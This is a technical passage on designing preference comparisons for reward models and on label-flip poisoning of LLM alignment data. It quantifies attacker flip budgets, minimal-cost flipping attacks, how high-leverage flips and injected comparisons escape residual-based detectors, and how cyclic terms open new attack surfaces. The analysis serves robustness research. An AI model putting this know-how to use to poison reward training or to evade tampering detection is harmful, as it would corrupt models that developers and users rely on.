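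However, every link of a path is a bridge. Flipping the label on the middle link of a ten-item path moves 25 margins, compared with nine for any flip in a star of the same size. The path is therefore a poor design against flips, even though it is the best design against noise when scores are far apart.

### The star with features

Now let a linear reward model score the items. Suppose the leaves' feature vectors have covariance matrix Γ, and the hub's features differ from the leaves' average by a vector a, the hub's offset. In a star, each feature difference is a leaf's deviation from the average minus the offset. Averaged over leaves, the cross terms vanish:

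average of zzᵀ = Γ + aaᵀ.

For two leaves drawn at random, z is the difference of two independent deviations, so the average of zzᵀ is 2Γ. With N comparisons, Σ is N(Γ + aaᵀ) for the star and 2NΓ for random pairs.

For even contests, the star's variance for any margin is therefore still at most twice that of random pairs. The offset between the hub and the leaves' average can only lower this ratio. In the direction of the offset, the ratio is 2/(1 + t²), where t is the size of the offset in standard deviations, so the star is more precise than random pairs in that direction when t is greater than 1. The same calculation applies to reward-model data with one reference response per prompt, with Γ as the covariance among responses to the same prompt.

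Damage in a star-shaped design does not stay local when the model uses features. Suppose the hub has features (0, 0) and three leaves have features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 1). Each leaf has a 10–10 record against the hub, and the attacker flips some of the hub's wins over A. The table gives the resulting change in each leaf's score relative to the hub.

| Leaf | One flip, free scores | One flip, features | Ten flips, free scores | Ten flips, features |
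|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.20 | +0.13 | infinite | +1.51 |
| B | 0 | −0.07 | 0 | −0.76 |
| C | 0 | +0.07 | 0 | +0.76 |

In the feature model, C's score is the sum of A's and B's. When A's score rises, the fit lowers B's to keep C's closer to the value implied by its 10–10 record. The unaltered labels for B and C limit the damage to A's score, but the scores of B and C become wrong too.

### When the hub is off-center

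All comparisons in a star share the hub's offset. If an attacker flips K of the hub's wins at random, the deviations of the individual leaves largely cancel, but the offset adds up K times. The curvature of the loss along the offset also grows, because all N comparisons measure that direction. To first order and for even contests, the margin between the average leaf and the hub moves by

4(K/N) · t²/(1 + t²).

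This depends on the fraction of labels flipped and never exceeds four times that fraction, however far away the hub is.

The comparison between leaves is usually what matters. The next table shows how far the margin between two leaves moves when they are one standard deviation apart along the offset. It assumes normally distributed leaves with equal variance in every direction, even contests, and 5% of labels flipped. The first attacker flips the hub's wins at random. The second uses the features to find labels whose reversal raises the margin, then flips a random selection of them.

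| Design | Hub's wins flipped at random | Labels chosen by feature |
|---|---|---|
| Star, hub at the average | 0 | 0.16 |
| Star, hub 1 SD away | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Star, hub 2 SD away | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Star, hub 3 SD away | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Random pairs | no hub | 0.11 |

A central hub stops the crude attack but gives the informed attacker more influence than random pairs do. A distant hub makes both attacks equally weak because the feature differences z are long. Doubling the length of every z doubles the shift in the gradient but quadruples the curvature.

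This argument assumes even contests, but a reference response whose features are far from the others' is often much better or much worse too. If the hub wins 95% of its comparisons, turning another 5% of all labels into losses moves the average margin by 0.75, compared with 0.20 from an even start. Turning the hub's 5% of losses into wins makes the margin infinite. The ideal hub therefore has unusual features but a typical reward.

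Random labeling errors also have a different effect when the hub is off-center. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) notes that, for Gaussian features, flips drawn independently of the features bias only the scale of the fitted weights, not their direction, so every ranking stays correct on average. This applies to random pairs of normally distributed responses, whose differences are centered on zero. In a star, the differences are centered on the hub's offset from the average leaf. If the hub is better or worse than the average leaf, random errors pull its win rate towards one half. Scaling down all the weights equally cannot in general reproduce that change, so the fitted weights also tilt along the offset.

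### Choosing an anchor in practice

Evidence from model evaluation supports the advice to choose a hub of typical quality. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 language models in turn as the hub, or anchor, on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They also had five judge models compare every pair of models, for about 866,000 comparisons in total. They then used Kendall's τ to measure how well each anchor's ranking agreed with the all-pairs ranking.

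The strongest and weakest models made the worst anchors. The largest gap in τ between the best and worst anchors for any one judge was 0.19 (0.96 versus 0.77). The gap reached 0.30 when measured against the human ranking from Chatbot Arena. The choice of anchor mattered at least as much as the choice of judge, since agreement between the all-pairs ranking and the human one varied by 0.18 across the five judges.

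OpenAI's o3, the top model, beat every competitor on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those prompts don't help rank the competitors. A prompt helps to separate two models only if they get different verdicts against the anchor. The verdicts were tied 39% of the time with o3 Mini, the most informative anchor, and 55% of the time with o3. To detect reliably that one model wins 55% of the untied prompts, a developer needs 617 untied prompts. This requires 1,012 prompts in total with o3 Mini and 1,372 with o3, both more than the benchmark's 750.

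Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise avoiding anchors where possible and otherwise choosing one that ranks near the middle. A trial with ten prompts was enough to identify the least informative anchors.

All anchors had the same budget, so the gap between them reflects the choice of anchor. The experiment doesn't test the factor of two, because the all-pairs ranking used about ten times as many comparisons as each star. It also fits a separate score for each model, so it covers only stars on a graph without features. The role of p(1−p) does carry over to reward models, because p(1−p) also shrinks there when a reference response nearly always wins or loses.

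### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators usually compare two responses to the same prompt, but the likelihood also allows pairs from different prompts. The total covariance of the features is the covariance within prompts plus the covariance between prompts' averages. Same-prompt pairs contribute twice the within-prompt covariance to Σ, and random cross-prompt pairs contribute twice the total covariance. For even contests, mixing prompts therefore never makes the estimate of any margin noisier. It also lets a developer estimate the weights of features that describe only the prompt, although those weights don't affect the choice between responses to one prompt.

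Sun and colleagues give a different argument for mixing prompts, based on label accuracy. They assume annotators make fewer mistakes when two rewards are further apart, and prove that random cross-prompt pairs have more accurate labels on average for common reward distributions. In their Gaussian example, annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly when the rewards for a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and 77.8% when it is 2.

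More accurate labels are not automatically more informative, since p(1−p) falls as the margin grows. For a given direction of z, a comparison contributes information about the size of the weights in proportion to

(margin)² · p(1−p),

which peaks at a margin of 2.4, where the better response wins 92% of the time. Two nearly identical responses make an even contest but contribute almost nothing, because their margin is close to zero. Cross-prompt pairs should therefore help most when the responses to each prompt are alike.

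Experiments by Sun and colleagues support this. They trained reward models on 40,000 simulated annotations for responses from six language models, then measured how much the best of 500 responses improved, as scored by the model that had supplied the labels. Cross-prompt comparisons produced larger improvements than same-prompt ones. In one follow-up, they built each same-prompt pair from the two middle-ranked of ten responses. Reward models trained on these pairs often failed to improve the responses, while cross-prompt pairs helped substantially. When each same-prompt pair instead combined the best and worst responses, the advantage of mixing prompts largely disappeared. Ordinary random pairs had reward gaps close to those of the middle-ranked pairs, which suggests that normal datasets have the same problem.

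The simulated annotator is a weakness of these experiments. It scores every response on a single scale, so it can easily compare a poem with an answer about taxes. People may be far less consistent when they judge answers to unrelated questions, and the extra noise could cancel the gain.

### Choosing comparisons by their information

A developer can also search directly for the comparisons that make H large. D-optimality, which maximizes the determinant of H, carries over unchanged. The determinant is now a sum over all sets of d comparisons instead of over spanning trees. Each set contributes the squared volume spanned by its feature differences, multiplied by the product of the comparisons' p(1−p) values. With one-hot features and one item as the zero point, that volume is 1 for a spanning tree and 0 for any other set.

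A related criterion, G-optimality, minimizes the largest variance among the margins of interest, much like minimizing the largest resistance in a graph. For even contests, the two criteria lead to the same designs, up to rounding, by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem. In such a design, every comparison has leverage d/N, and no candidate left out has a larger zᵀΣ⁻¹z. A star graph does not meet this condition, because its own comparisons have leverage 1/m, while zᵀΣ⁻¹z for a comparison between two leaves is 2/m.

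Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prefer the determinant because it spreads information over all directions, and too little information in any one direction can lead to wrong rankings. Their method picks comparisons one at a time, updating the estimate of p(1−p) as labels arrive, and is D-optimal in the limit. They note that earlier methods that leave out p(1−p) lack this guarantee. The method also chooses the annotator, and the most reliable annotator isn't always the most informative. The peak at 2.4 explains why, since a very reliable annotator's answer on an easy pair is almost certain in advance and so adds little information.

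Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, tested eight selection methods on responses from three language models with two to eight billion parameters. In each round, a method chose between 125 and 1,000 comparisons from 20,000 candidates, a simulated annotator labeled them, and a small neural network was retrained on all the labels so far. D-optimal selection on the network's last-layer features gave the best rankings and the best top responses, and its results varied less between runs. It beat choosing pairs with predicted odds near even and choosing pairs with the largest predicted gap. Smaller batches worked better, and allowing cross-prompt pairs improved every method.

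In a two-dimensional illustration, Shen and colleagues saw D-optimal selection compare many points with the same anchor, forming a star. The derivation above suggests when a star has a larger determinant than random pairs. The star's determinant, that of Γ + aaᵀ, is 1 + t² times that of Γ, while the determinant for random pairs, that of 2Γ, is 2^d times that of Γ. With two features, the star is therefore better once its hub is more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average. With ten features, the hub would have to be about 32 standard deviations away, so a good design needs many anchors.

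### Do designs chosen against noise also protect against flips?

Star-shaped and other comparison designs behave the same way with features to some extent, because the variance wᵀH⁻¹w also limits how much K flips can change the margin along w. But this is only an upper bound, and two designs with the same H can differ greatly in how close an attacker can get to it.

Suppose two designs compare items with 4,096 features, and every feature difference has length 1. The first uses 4,096 perpendicular differences and repeats each comparison 39 times. The second uses 160,000 distinct differences in random directions. Both have almost the same Σ, and when contests are even, both estimate the margin for a difference of length 1 with a standard error of about 0.32. In the first design, an attacker can flip about 20 labels to make all 39 results for one difference agree, which makes the estimated margin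 for that difference infinite. In the second, the 20 most effective flips change the estimated margin along a new direction by only about 0.13, because no comparison is closely aligned with that direction.

The repeated design is the feature version of a tree. Each margin depends only on its own labels, so damage stays local but is easy to inflict. Optimal-design methods can easily produce something similar. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) uses D-optimal design to control the worst-case variance and cites an algorithm that needs only d distinct queries to come within a factor of order √d of the optimum. But as Röttger and colleagues observe for choice experiments, many designs typically share the same optimal information matrix, so developers can choose one with many distinct comparisons without losing precision.

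Selecting comparisons one at a time can temporarily give a single label high leverage. Adding a comparison multiplies the determinant by 1 + g, where g is p(1−p)·zᵀH⁻¹z before the addition, so the method picks the comparison with the largest g. That comparison then has leverage g/(1 + g), which is 0.9 if g is 9. The remedy is to collect several different comparisons in the same direction as z before relying on the result.

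A defense can also conflict with the design. D-optimal selection favors long feature differences because they carry more information when contests are equally close to even. Trim-K, the defense from *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, discards the longest differences first. A developer who combined the two would collect the most informative labels and then discard many of them.

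The two goals also require different allocations of labels. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimality are the wrong targets when the aim is to learn which response in each pair is better. Both criteria shrink confidence intervals regardless of where they lie, but the better response is identified only once the margin's interval excludes zero, however wide that interval is. Their design therefore divides each margin's standard error by the size of the margin and minimizes the largest ratio. In their example, one of d unrelated pairs has a small margin ε and the rest have margins of 1. A G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² labels, and a greedy version of their approach needs d + 1/ε², ignoring logarithms.

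For unrelated pairs, the standard error of a margin falls as 1/√n with n labels, so keeping it a fixed fraction of the margin requires n to grow as 1/margin². Erasing a small margin takes about n × margin/4 label flips, so keeping that number the same for every pair requires n to grow only as 1/margin. The table compares three ways of dividing 19,900 labels among 99 pairs with margin 1 and one pair with margin 0.1.

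| Labels per pair | Clear pairs | Close pair | Close margin in standard errors | Flips to erase a clear margin | Flips to erase the close margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 199 | 199 | 0.7 | 46 | 5 |
| In proportion to 1/margin² | 100 | 10,000 | 5.0 | 23 | 250 |
| In proportion to 1/margin | 183 | 1,783 | 2.1 | 42 | 45 |

Designing for noise, as Zhao and Jun do, raises the number of flips needed for a successful attack from 5 to 23. Designing for flips raises it to 42 but leaves the close margin only 2.1 standard errors from zero. The noise-based design also changes which pairs are weakest. It allocates half the budget to the close pair, and the clear pairs, whose answers seemed safe, become the easiest to reverse.

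## What becomes of the cyclic part of the data, and can it still reveal tampering?

If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, no three scores can match all three records, so any Bradley–Terry fit leaves part of the data unexplained. For a fixed list of items, the unexplained part consists of cycles like this one, and analysts search it for false labels. When the model scores items from their features, a second kind of pattern also goes unexplained. The usual ways of collecting preference data for reward models remove most or all of the cycles.

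### Gradient, curl and harmonic parts

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, treat comparison data as a flow along the edges of the comparison graph. Let yᵢⱼ be the strength of the preference for i over j, such as the log-odds of i's record against j, so that yⱼᵢ = −yᵢⱼ. The flow is a gradient if some list of scores satisfies yᵢⱼ = sᵢ − sⱼ on every edge. The curl of a triangle is the sum around it,

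y_AB + y_BC + y_CA.

It is zero for any gradient, because each score then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign.

The three items in the earlier example have records A–B 3–1, B–C 2–1 and A–C 4–3. The log-odds are 1.10, 0.69 and 0.29, so the curl is 1.10 + 0.69 − 0.29 = 1.50. A least-squares fit that weights the pairs equally assigns a third of the curl to each pair. In the remaining gradient, A leads B by 0.60, B leads C by 0.19 and A leads C by 0.79. Weighting each pair by its number of comparisons instead gives leads of 0.58, 0.00 and 0.58, close to the Bradley–Terry fit of 0.54, 0.03 and 0.57.

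Inconsistency can also run around loops longer than a triangle. If six items are compared in a ring, each only with its two neighbors, and each usually beats the next, the graph has no triangles and therefore no curl, yet no scores fit the results. Jiang and colleagues call this kind of inconsistency harmonic. Their Hodge decomposition splits every flow into a gradient, a part made of triangular cycles and a harmonic part, which are orthogonal to one another. For a graph with n items, E edges and K connected pieces, the gradients have n − K dimensions and the two cyclic parts together have E − n + K.

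The harmonic part vanishes if triangles can fill in every loop, as they can when every pair of items has been compared. *HodgeRank with Information Maximization for Crowdsourced Pairwise Ranking Aggregation* (Xu, Xiong and colleagues, 2017) recommends choosing comparisons so that this part vanishes, because in a long cycle someone can make any item the winner by deleting comparisons that item lost. The paper also extends the decomposition to several annotators per pair, adding one part for disagreement among annotators about the same pair and another for position bias, the tendency to favor an item because of where it appears.

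Jiang and colleagues call the size of the cyclic part a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. If it is small, scores explain most of the data. If it is large but consists mostly of triangular cycles, the order of closely ranked items is doubtful, but the broad order may still hold. For example, food critics' preferences might form a cycle among hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, but still rank truffles above all three.

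The certificate does not rule out tampering. In the five-item example from Agarwal and colleagues, an attacker changed three win rates and left every cycle consistent. In the clustered design of ten items, the E–F link is not on any cycle, so an attacker can rewrite its record without changing the cyclic part of the data.

### Why reversing a cycle changes nothing

For a comparison between i and j, the log-probability of the recorded result equals the winner's score minus log(e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ)). Adding this up over all comparisons gives

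ℓ(u) = Σ Wᵢuᵢ − Σ log(e^(uᵢ) + e^(uⱼ)),

where Wᵢ is item i's total number of wins. The second sum depends on who met whom but not on who won. The labels therefore affect the fit only through each item's win total.

Suppose A beat B in one comparison, B beat C in another and C beat A in a third. If all three results are reversed, each item loses one win and gains another, so the win totals and the fitted scores stay the same. The same is true for a cycle of any length. Conversely, if two sets of results have the same win totals, reversing cycles can turn one into the other.

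In the three-item example, A has 7 wins, B has 3 and C has 4. Four sets of records are compatible with these totals, and all four give exactly the same fitted scores:

| A–B | B–C | A–C | Ways to arrange the results | Probability given the totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4–0 | 3–0 | 3–4 | 35 | 4% |
| 3–1 | 2–1 | 4–3 | 420 | 49% |
| 2–2 | 1–2 | 5–2 | 378 | 44% |
| 1–3 | 0–3 | 6–1 | 28 | 3% |

An attacker who reverses a cycle gains nothing from the three flips, but a defender can use the last column as a test. Since the likelihood depends only on the totals, every arrangement of results with the same totals is equally likely, whatever the true scores are, so counting arrangements gives exact probabilities. If the records match the last row, either a 3% event has happened or something other than a Bradley–Terry model produced the labels.

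This test can only detect tampering that creates unusual cycles. An attacker who turns some of A's losses into wins changes the totals, and the test takes the new totals as given.

Attackers can manipulate HodgeRank in much the same way as maximum likelihood. Reversing a cycle also leaves the scores unchanged if HodgeRank fits the individual results, coded as +1 and −1. If it fits log-odds, reversing a cycle changes the scores somewhat, because log-odds are not a linear function of wins.

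### Three parts instead of two

To repeat the argument for features, fix an order within each comparison. Let z be the first response's features minus the second's, whoever won, and let y be 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the linear model is

ℓ(θ) = θ·(Σ yz) − Σ log(1 + e^(θ·z)).

The labels now affect the fit only through Σ yz, a list of d numbers. With one-hot features, knowing this sum is the same as knowing the win totals.

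Let the list δ record how much each comparison's label changes. The fit stays the same exactly when Σ δz = 0. Since z = Xᵀ(eᵢ − eⱼ), this sum equals Xᵀ times the list of changes in win totals. It is zero if no total changes, as when a cycle is reversed, or if the totals change in a pattern uncorrelated with every feature.

Changes to the labels of N comparisons therefore have three parts at right angles to one another. If the data determine all d weights, the parts are:

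- **an expressible part**, which has d dimensions and consists of patterns of the form θ·z;
- **a score-like part**, which has n − K − d dimensions and consists of score gaps that the features cannot produce;
- **a cyclic part**, which has N − n + K dimensions and which no scores can produce.

(The last count includes disagreements between repeated comparisons of the same pair.)

Three items with one feature are enough to show all three parts. Suppose the feature is length, and A, B and C have lengths 1, 0 and −1. Each pair has met ten times, with A beating B 8–2, B beating C 6–4 and A beating C 6–4. The table shows how each record's wins above 5–5 split into the three parts. If we treat each record as one entry, each part has one dimension.

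| Part | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expressible | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Score-like | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Cyclic | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The expressible row is proportional to the differences in length. The score-like row is the pattern we would expect if B were worse than its length suggests. A classical model with a free score for B can fit this pattern, but the length model cannot, because B's length is halfway between those of A and C.

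The length model fits a weight of 0.42 to these records. It would fit the same weight to the expressible row alone, which corresponds to records of 6–4, 6–4 and 7–3. The classical model's fit depends on the first two rows together, so it is the same as for records of 7–3, 5–5 and 7–3.

With 4,096 features, HH-RLHF has 4,096 expressible dimensions, 155,904 score-like ones and no cyclic ones. Free scores could therefore fit everything in the dataset that a linear reward model fails to fit.

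### The fewest flips for a target reward

In *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025) use the fact that many label changes have no effect on the learned reward function. They consider an attacker who already has a set of flips that produces the desired reward function, and ask how few flips would produce exactly the same one. To make the problem tractable, they let the attacker change the probability of each label continuously and assume that training minimizes the expected loss. With fixed features, finding the smallest attack is then a linear program that minimizes the total change in label probabilities while keeping Σ δz the same and every probability between 0 and 1.

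Suppose the three records in the table had all been 5–5 and an attacker flipped five labels to produce 8–2, 6–4 and 6–4. The attack's expressible part is (1, 1, 2). Any attack with the same effect must have the same expressible part, so its entries, multiplied by 1, 1 and 2 respectively, must add up to 1² + 1² + 2² = 6. Each flip adds at most 2 to this sum, so the attacker needs at least three flips. Flipping three of C's wins over A is enough. It gives 5–5, 5–5 and 8–2, and the fitted weight is again 0.42.

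The general lower bound is the squared length of the expressible part divided by its largest entry. If the expressible part keeps all the label probabilities between 0 and 1, it is itself a possible attack, and its total size, four flips in this example, is an upper bound.

Kusaka and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with normally distributed features. One attack flipped 10% of the labels at random. The other adapted an existing method, RLHFPoison, to make the model reward a single feature. For both attacks, flips became redundant once the dataset had about five times as many comparisons as features.

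A rough calculation explains this threshold for random flips. The expressible part of K random flips has a squared length of about Kd/N. If that part is spread over all N comparisons like normal noise, its absolute values sum to about 0.8√(Kd). With K = N/10, this sum is smaller than K once N exceeds 6.4d. The linear program can find a change with a smaller sum than the expressible part, so savings should begin at a slightly smaller N.

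As the dataset grew, the savings increased more slowly for RLHFPoison than for random flips, probably because choosing flips by feature wastes fewer of them to begin with. An attacker also has to round the solution to whole labels. With one label per comparison and a large dataset, rounding changed the model's predicted preferences about a tenth as much as the original attack did. Kusaka and colleagues also saved flips when they trained whole language models.

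They prove that adding features never makes an exact target easier to reach, as long as the original features can express the target reward, and they suggest that models with more features are more robust. This seems to conflict with the rise in average leverage, d/N, as features are added. A small example shows how both can be true.

Suppose two prompts have 100 evenly split comparisons each, and the only feature differs by 2 between the responses to the first prompt and by 1 between those to the second. The attacker wants a weight of 0.2, which gives margins of 0.4 and 0.2. The smallest attack flips about 12 labels at the first prompt, where each flip counts double, and the resulting weight also sets the margin at the second prompt. If an added feature lets the two margins vary independently, the attacker has to produce each margin separately, which takes about 10 flips at the first prompt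 and 5 at the second. Reaching the exact target then takes about 15 flips instead of 12.

If the attacker cares only about the second prompt, however, adding a feature makes the attack easier. Moving that prompt's margin to 0.2 takes 12 flips with one feature and 5 with two. More features therefore make it harder to reproduce a reward function everywhere but easier to change a few margins. Changing a few margins is the more natural aim for someone who wants a model to favor a particular product or opinion, so the claim that extra features add robustness is misleading unless it specifies what the attacker wants.

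### Searching the residual for false labels

Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Statistical Ranking*, developed a robust version of HodgeRank that looks for false labels in the cyclic part. It gives every comparison its own correction c, so that

y = sᵢ − sⱼ + c + noise,

and fits scores and corrections together by least squares, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute corrections. The penalty keeps most corrections at zero, and the comparisons with nonzero corrections are the suspects. The scores can absorb any gradient, so only the cyclic part of the data determines the corrections. The method first looks for a small set of corrections that explains the cycles, and then fits scores to the corrected data.

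In simulations with 16 items and 1,000 comparisons, Xu and colleagues reversed a random share of the results and measured how often the method ranked a reversed comparison as more suspicious than an unaltered one. It did so 99.9% of the time with 10% reversed, 98.3% with 30% and 90.3% with 40%. With 50% reversed, it performed at chance level, which is the best any method can do.

These conditions are very favorable for detecting tampering. Every honest result followed the true order, so any contradiction was a sign of tampering. In Bradley–Terry data, honest upsets look like false labels. The simulated errors were also random, while an attacker can choose comparisons that lie on few cycles.

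The usual ways of collecting preference data make the search harder still. Comparing one pair per prompt leaves no cycles to search. Ranking several responses produces many triangles, but pairs taken from a single ranking never contradict one another. To get cycles that could contain contradictions, a developer would have to ask for separate judgments of overlapping pairs, preferably from different annotators.

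Features can also help check the labels. *Robust Subjective Visual Property Prediction from Crowdsourced Pairwise Labels* (Fu, Hospedales and colleagues, 2015) used the same kind of correction in a model that predicts how interesting an image or video is from its features. The method then looks for errors in everything the features cannot express, whether cyclic or score-like. It therefore works with a single comparison per pair, whereas majority voting needs several. It can also flag a label that most annotators gave but that conflicts with the rest of the data.

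For HH-RLHF, false labels could then leave a trace in the 155,904 score-like dimensions, where the graph shows none. But a trace wouldn't prove tampering, because if one response is better for a reason the features don't capture, its honest label looks just as suspicious as a false one. A cycle is stronger evidence against the model, since no reward function can produce it.

The trace a flipped label leaves depends on the comparison's leverage, h. To first order, an attacker who flips the label moves the fitted probability towards the false label by h, so the residual (the gap between the label and its fitted probability) changes by only 1 − h. The table compares this change with the shift in the pair's own margin, which is 2√h standard errors for even contests.

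| Leverage | Change in own margin, in standard errors | Share of the flip left in the residual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 (HH-RLHF average) | 0.3 | 97% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 10% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 0% |

The flips that do the most damage are thus the hardest to find, and the same is true of groups of changes. Each of the ten E–F comparisons in the clustered design has leverage 0.1, so a single flip leaves 90% of its size in the residual. But if an attacker shifts all ten results by the same amount, the change is a pure gradient and leaves no residual. Injected comparisons can escape detection in even smaller numbers. If no honest pair differs in the number of citations and an attacker adds two that do, each has leverage of about 0.5, and as long as they agree with each other, the model fits them with no sign of conflict.

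Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, adapted the idea to neural reward models and to DPO. Their method, R³M, adds a correction c to the margin m by which the model favors the recorded winner, and charges a penalty of ρ|c| with ρ between 0 and 1. The best correction is

c = max(log(1/ρ − 1) − m, 0).

R³M corrects a label when the model gives the recorded winner a probability p below 1 − ρ. The correction reduces the label's pull on the weights from 1 − p to ρ. With ρ = 0.5, for example, R³M corrects every label with p below 0.5, and it reduces the pull of a label with p = 0.1 from 0.9 to 0.5. But a comparison with leverage close to 1 makes the model fit that comparison's label, so m is large and R³M makes no correction.

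Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error of the fitted margins is at most of order (s + q)/N, where s is the number of corrupted labels and q is the number of reward values to estimate. If a fixed share of the labels is corrupted, more data may therefore not eliminate the error. The theorem also sets the penalty so high that any nonzero correction adds more to the penalty than it gains in likelihood. Every correction is then zero and R³M is the same as ordinary maximum likelihood, so the theorem gives no evidence that the corrections help.

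The experiments use a lower penalty and are more informative. R³M did better than standard training on three simulated robot-control tasks with several kinds of labeling error. Its DPO version also beat ordinary DPO on dialogue and summarization with Llama-2 7B, as judged by another language model. The experiments use random and simulated errors, so they do not test an attacker who deliberately picks comparisons with high leverage.

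When annotators rank several responses at once, one careless or dishonest ranking produces many false pairwise comparisons. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026) therefore groups the corrections for each ranking, and its penalty tends to keep the whole group or set it to zero.

### Do richer features expose more cycles?

Pooling honest annotators can create cycles, so a cycle is not necessarily a sign of tampering. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but in the pooled data A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 2/3.

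Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, study how such cycles interact with the choice of features. They allow the reward to be any function of the features, linear or not, and measure its excess loss, which is how much worse it predicts the pooled preferences than a model that matches them exactly. This loss is the sum of an embedding loss and an agreement cost. The embedding loss is the information lost when different responses have the same features. The agreement cost is the remaining loss, which arises when no reward matches the preferences still visible through the features.

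In their example, the three responses in a cycle like the one above have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third, so it gives them equal rewards and predicts even odds, although the third wins two times out of three. A model that uses both features can tell all three apart, but no reward can match the log-odds in the data. These add up to 3 log 2 ≈ 2.08 around the cycle, while the differences of any reward add up to zero.

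With either one feature or both, the best reward is the same for all three responses, and its excess loss is 0.057 for each pair of different responses. Adding the second feature only changes how this loss is classified, from entirely embedding loss to entirely agreement cost.

Dong, Yu and Poupart prove a lower bound on the agreement cost that grows with the square of the sum around each triangle, a sum that Jiang and colleagues call the curl. If we draw pairs at random from the three responses, allowing a response to be paired with itself, the bound is 0.012 and the true value is 0.038.

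They tested the tradeoff on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and the human judgments in MT-Bench. As the number of feature dimensions grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The total was often lowest at an intermediate dimension, so they conclude that the richest features can be a poor choice.

That conclusion does not follow from the decomposition. If the richer features can distinguish everything the poorer ones can, they allow every reward the poorer ones allow, so the lowest achievable loss cannot rise. Where the measured total did rise, the cause must be how the rewards were fitted or restricted, for instance an optimizer that stopped before reaching the best fit. Overfitting is a good reason to limit the number of features, but it is a separate problem from cycles.

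In the three-part split for linear rewards, adding features moves dimensions from the score-like part to the expressible part and leaves the cyclic part unchanged. A defender then has less residual to search, and the model may now fit false labels that once stood out. The cyclic part is the only part that no reward function can fit, however rich its features.

Dong, Yu and Poupart also examine a process that trains the features and the reward together while shifting the data towards highly rewarded responses. The process does not guarantee that either term of the loss shrinks from one round to the next. It can stabilise only if the reward is constant over the responses in the data, in which case the reward no longer ranks them.

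### Models with a cyclic term

A developer who believes the cycles are real can model them. The General Preference Model represents each response by a vector v and sets the log-odds between two responses to vᵀWv′, where W is a skew-symmetric matrix, so that swapping the responses reverses the sign. This can produce cycles like rock, paper, scissors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that the model cannot always represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. With two-dimensional vectors it never can, and for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle for which it cannot.

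Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model therefore adds an ordinary reward:

log-odds = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′.

A response with a high enough reward then beats every member of any cycle. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, the hybrid based on the two-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 57.6%, against 56.4% for the best General Preference Model and 55.9% for Bradley–Terry. With Llama 3.1 8B, the three scored 71.0%, 70.1% and 70.1%. These gains are small, and removing single components of the hybrid changed its average by −1.1 to +0.6 points, so differences of about one point may not mean much.

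The model also does not separate the two parts cleanly. In a true Hodge decomposition, each response's cyclic term averages to zero over all its opponents. The same would be true here if the vectors averaged to zero, but in a trained two-dimensional version their average was about (0.13, −0.51), which has length 0.53. A response's average cyclic term can therefore reach about half of the term's maximum, and it acts as a second, hidden reward.

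A cyclic term also gives attackers something new to change. Reversing a cycle has no effect on a Bradley–Terry reward, but it can alter vᵀWv′ and so change which response the model prefers. With three items, two score gaps and one free cyclic term fit all three pairwise records exactly, so a defender who compares fitted and observed records finds no discrepancy, however the attacker has changed the data.

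## Which prompt-response regions are poorly constrained, and which are easy to shift?

A margin is poorly constrained when the responses that annotators compared rarely differed in the way its two responses do. Flipping labels can shift the margin only if some of the compared responses did differ in that way. The weight on citations in the politeness example is therefore poorly constrained, but no number of flipped labels changes it.

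### Thin coverage and absent coverage

Suppose m comparisons measure one direction, each with a feature difference of length a, and no other comparison has any component along it. Training adds a ridge penalty, (λ/2)θ², to the summed loss, which pulls the coefficient θ towards zero. The comparisons give the loss a curvature of v·m·a², where v is p(1−p), and the penalty adds λ. A flip changes the gradient by a, so the coefficient moves by about

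a / (v·m·a² + λ).

With a = 1, v = 0.25 and λ = 0.1, flipping one label changes the coefficient by 2.86 if m = 1, by 0.38 if m = 10 and by 0.04 if m = 100. If m = 0, there is no label to flip, so the shift is zero.

The formula assumes small changes, but reversing the only comparison in a direction is a large one. With a single win, the best fit solves 1 − σ(θ) = 0.1θ, which gives θ = 1.63, and reversing the label gives −1.63. The exact shift is 3.26, somewhat more than the formula's 2.86, because the curvature falls as the coefficient moves away from zero.

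The next table gives exact shifts for honest records of 1–0, 5–5 and 50–50. The injected comparison also has length 1 and, for m = 1, contradicts the honest result. The last column is 1/√(v·m·a² + λ), a common measure of the coefficient's uncertainty.

| Honest comparisons | Shift from one flip | Shift from one injected comparison | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.63 | 3.16 |
| 1 | 3.26 | 1.63 | 1.69 |
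| 10 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.62 |
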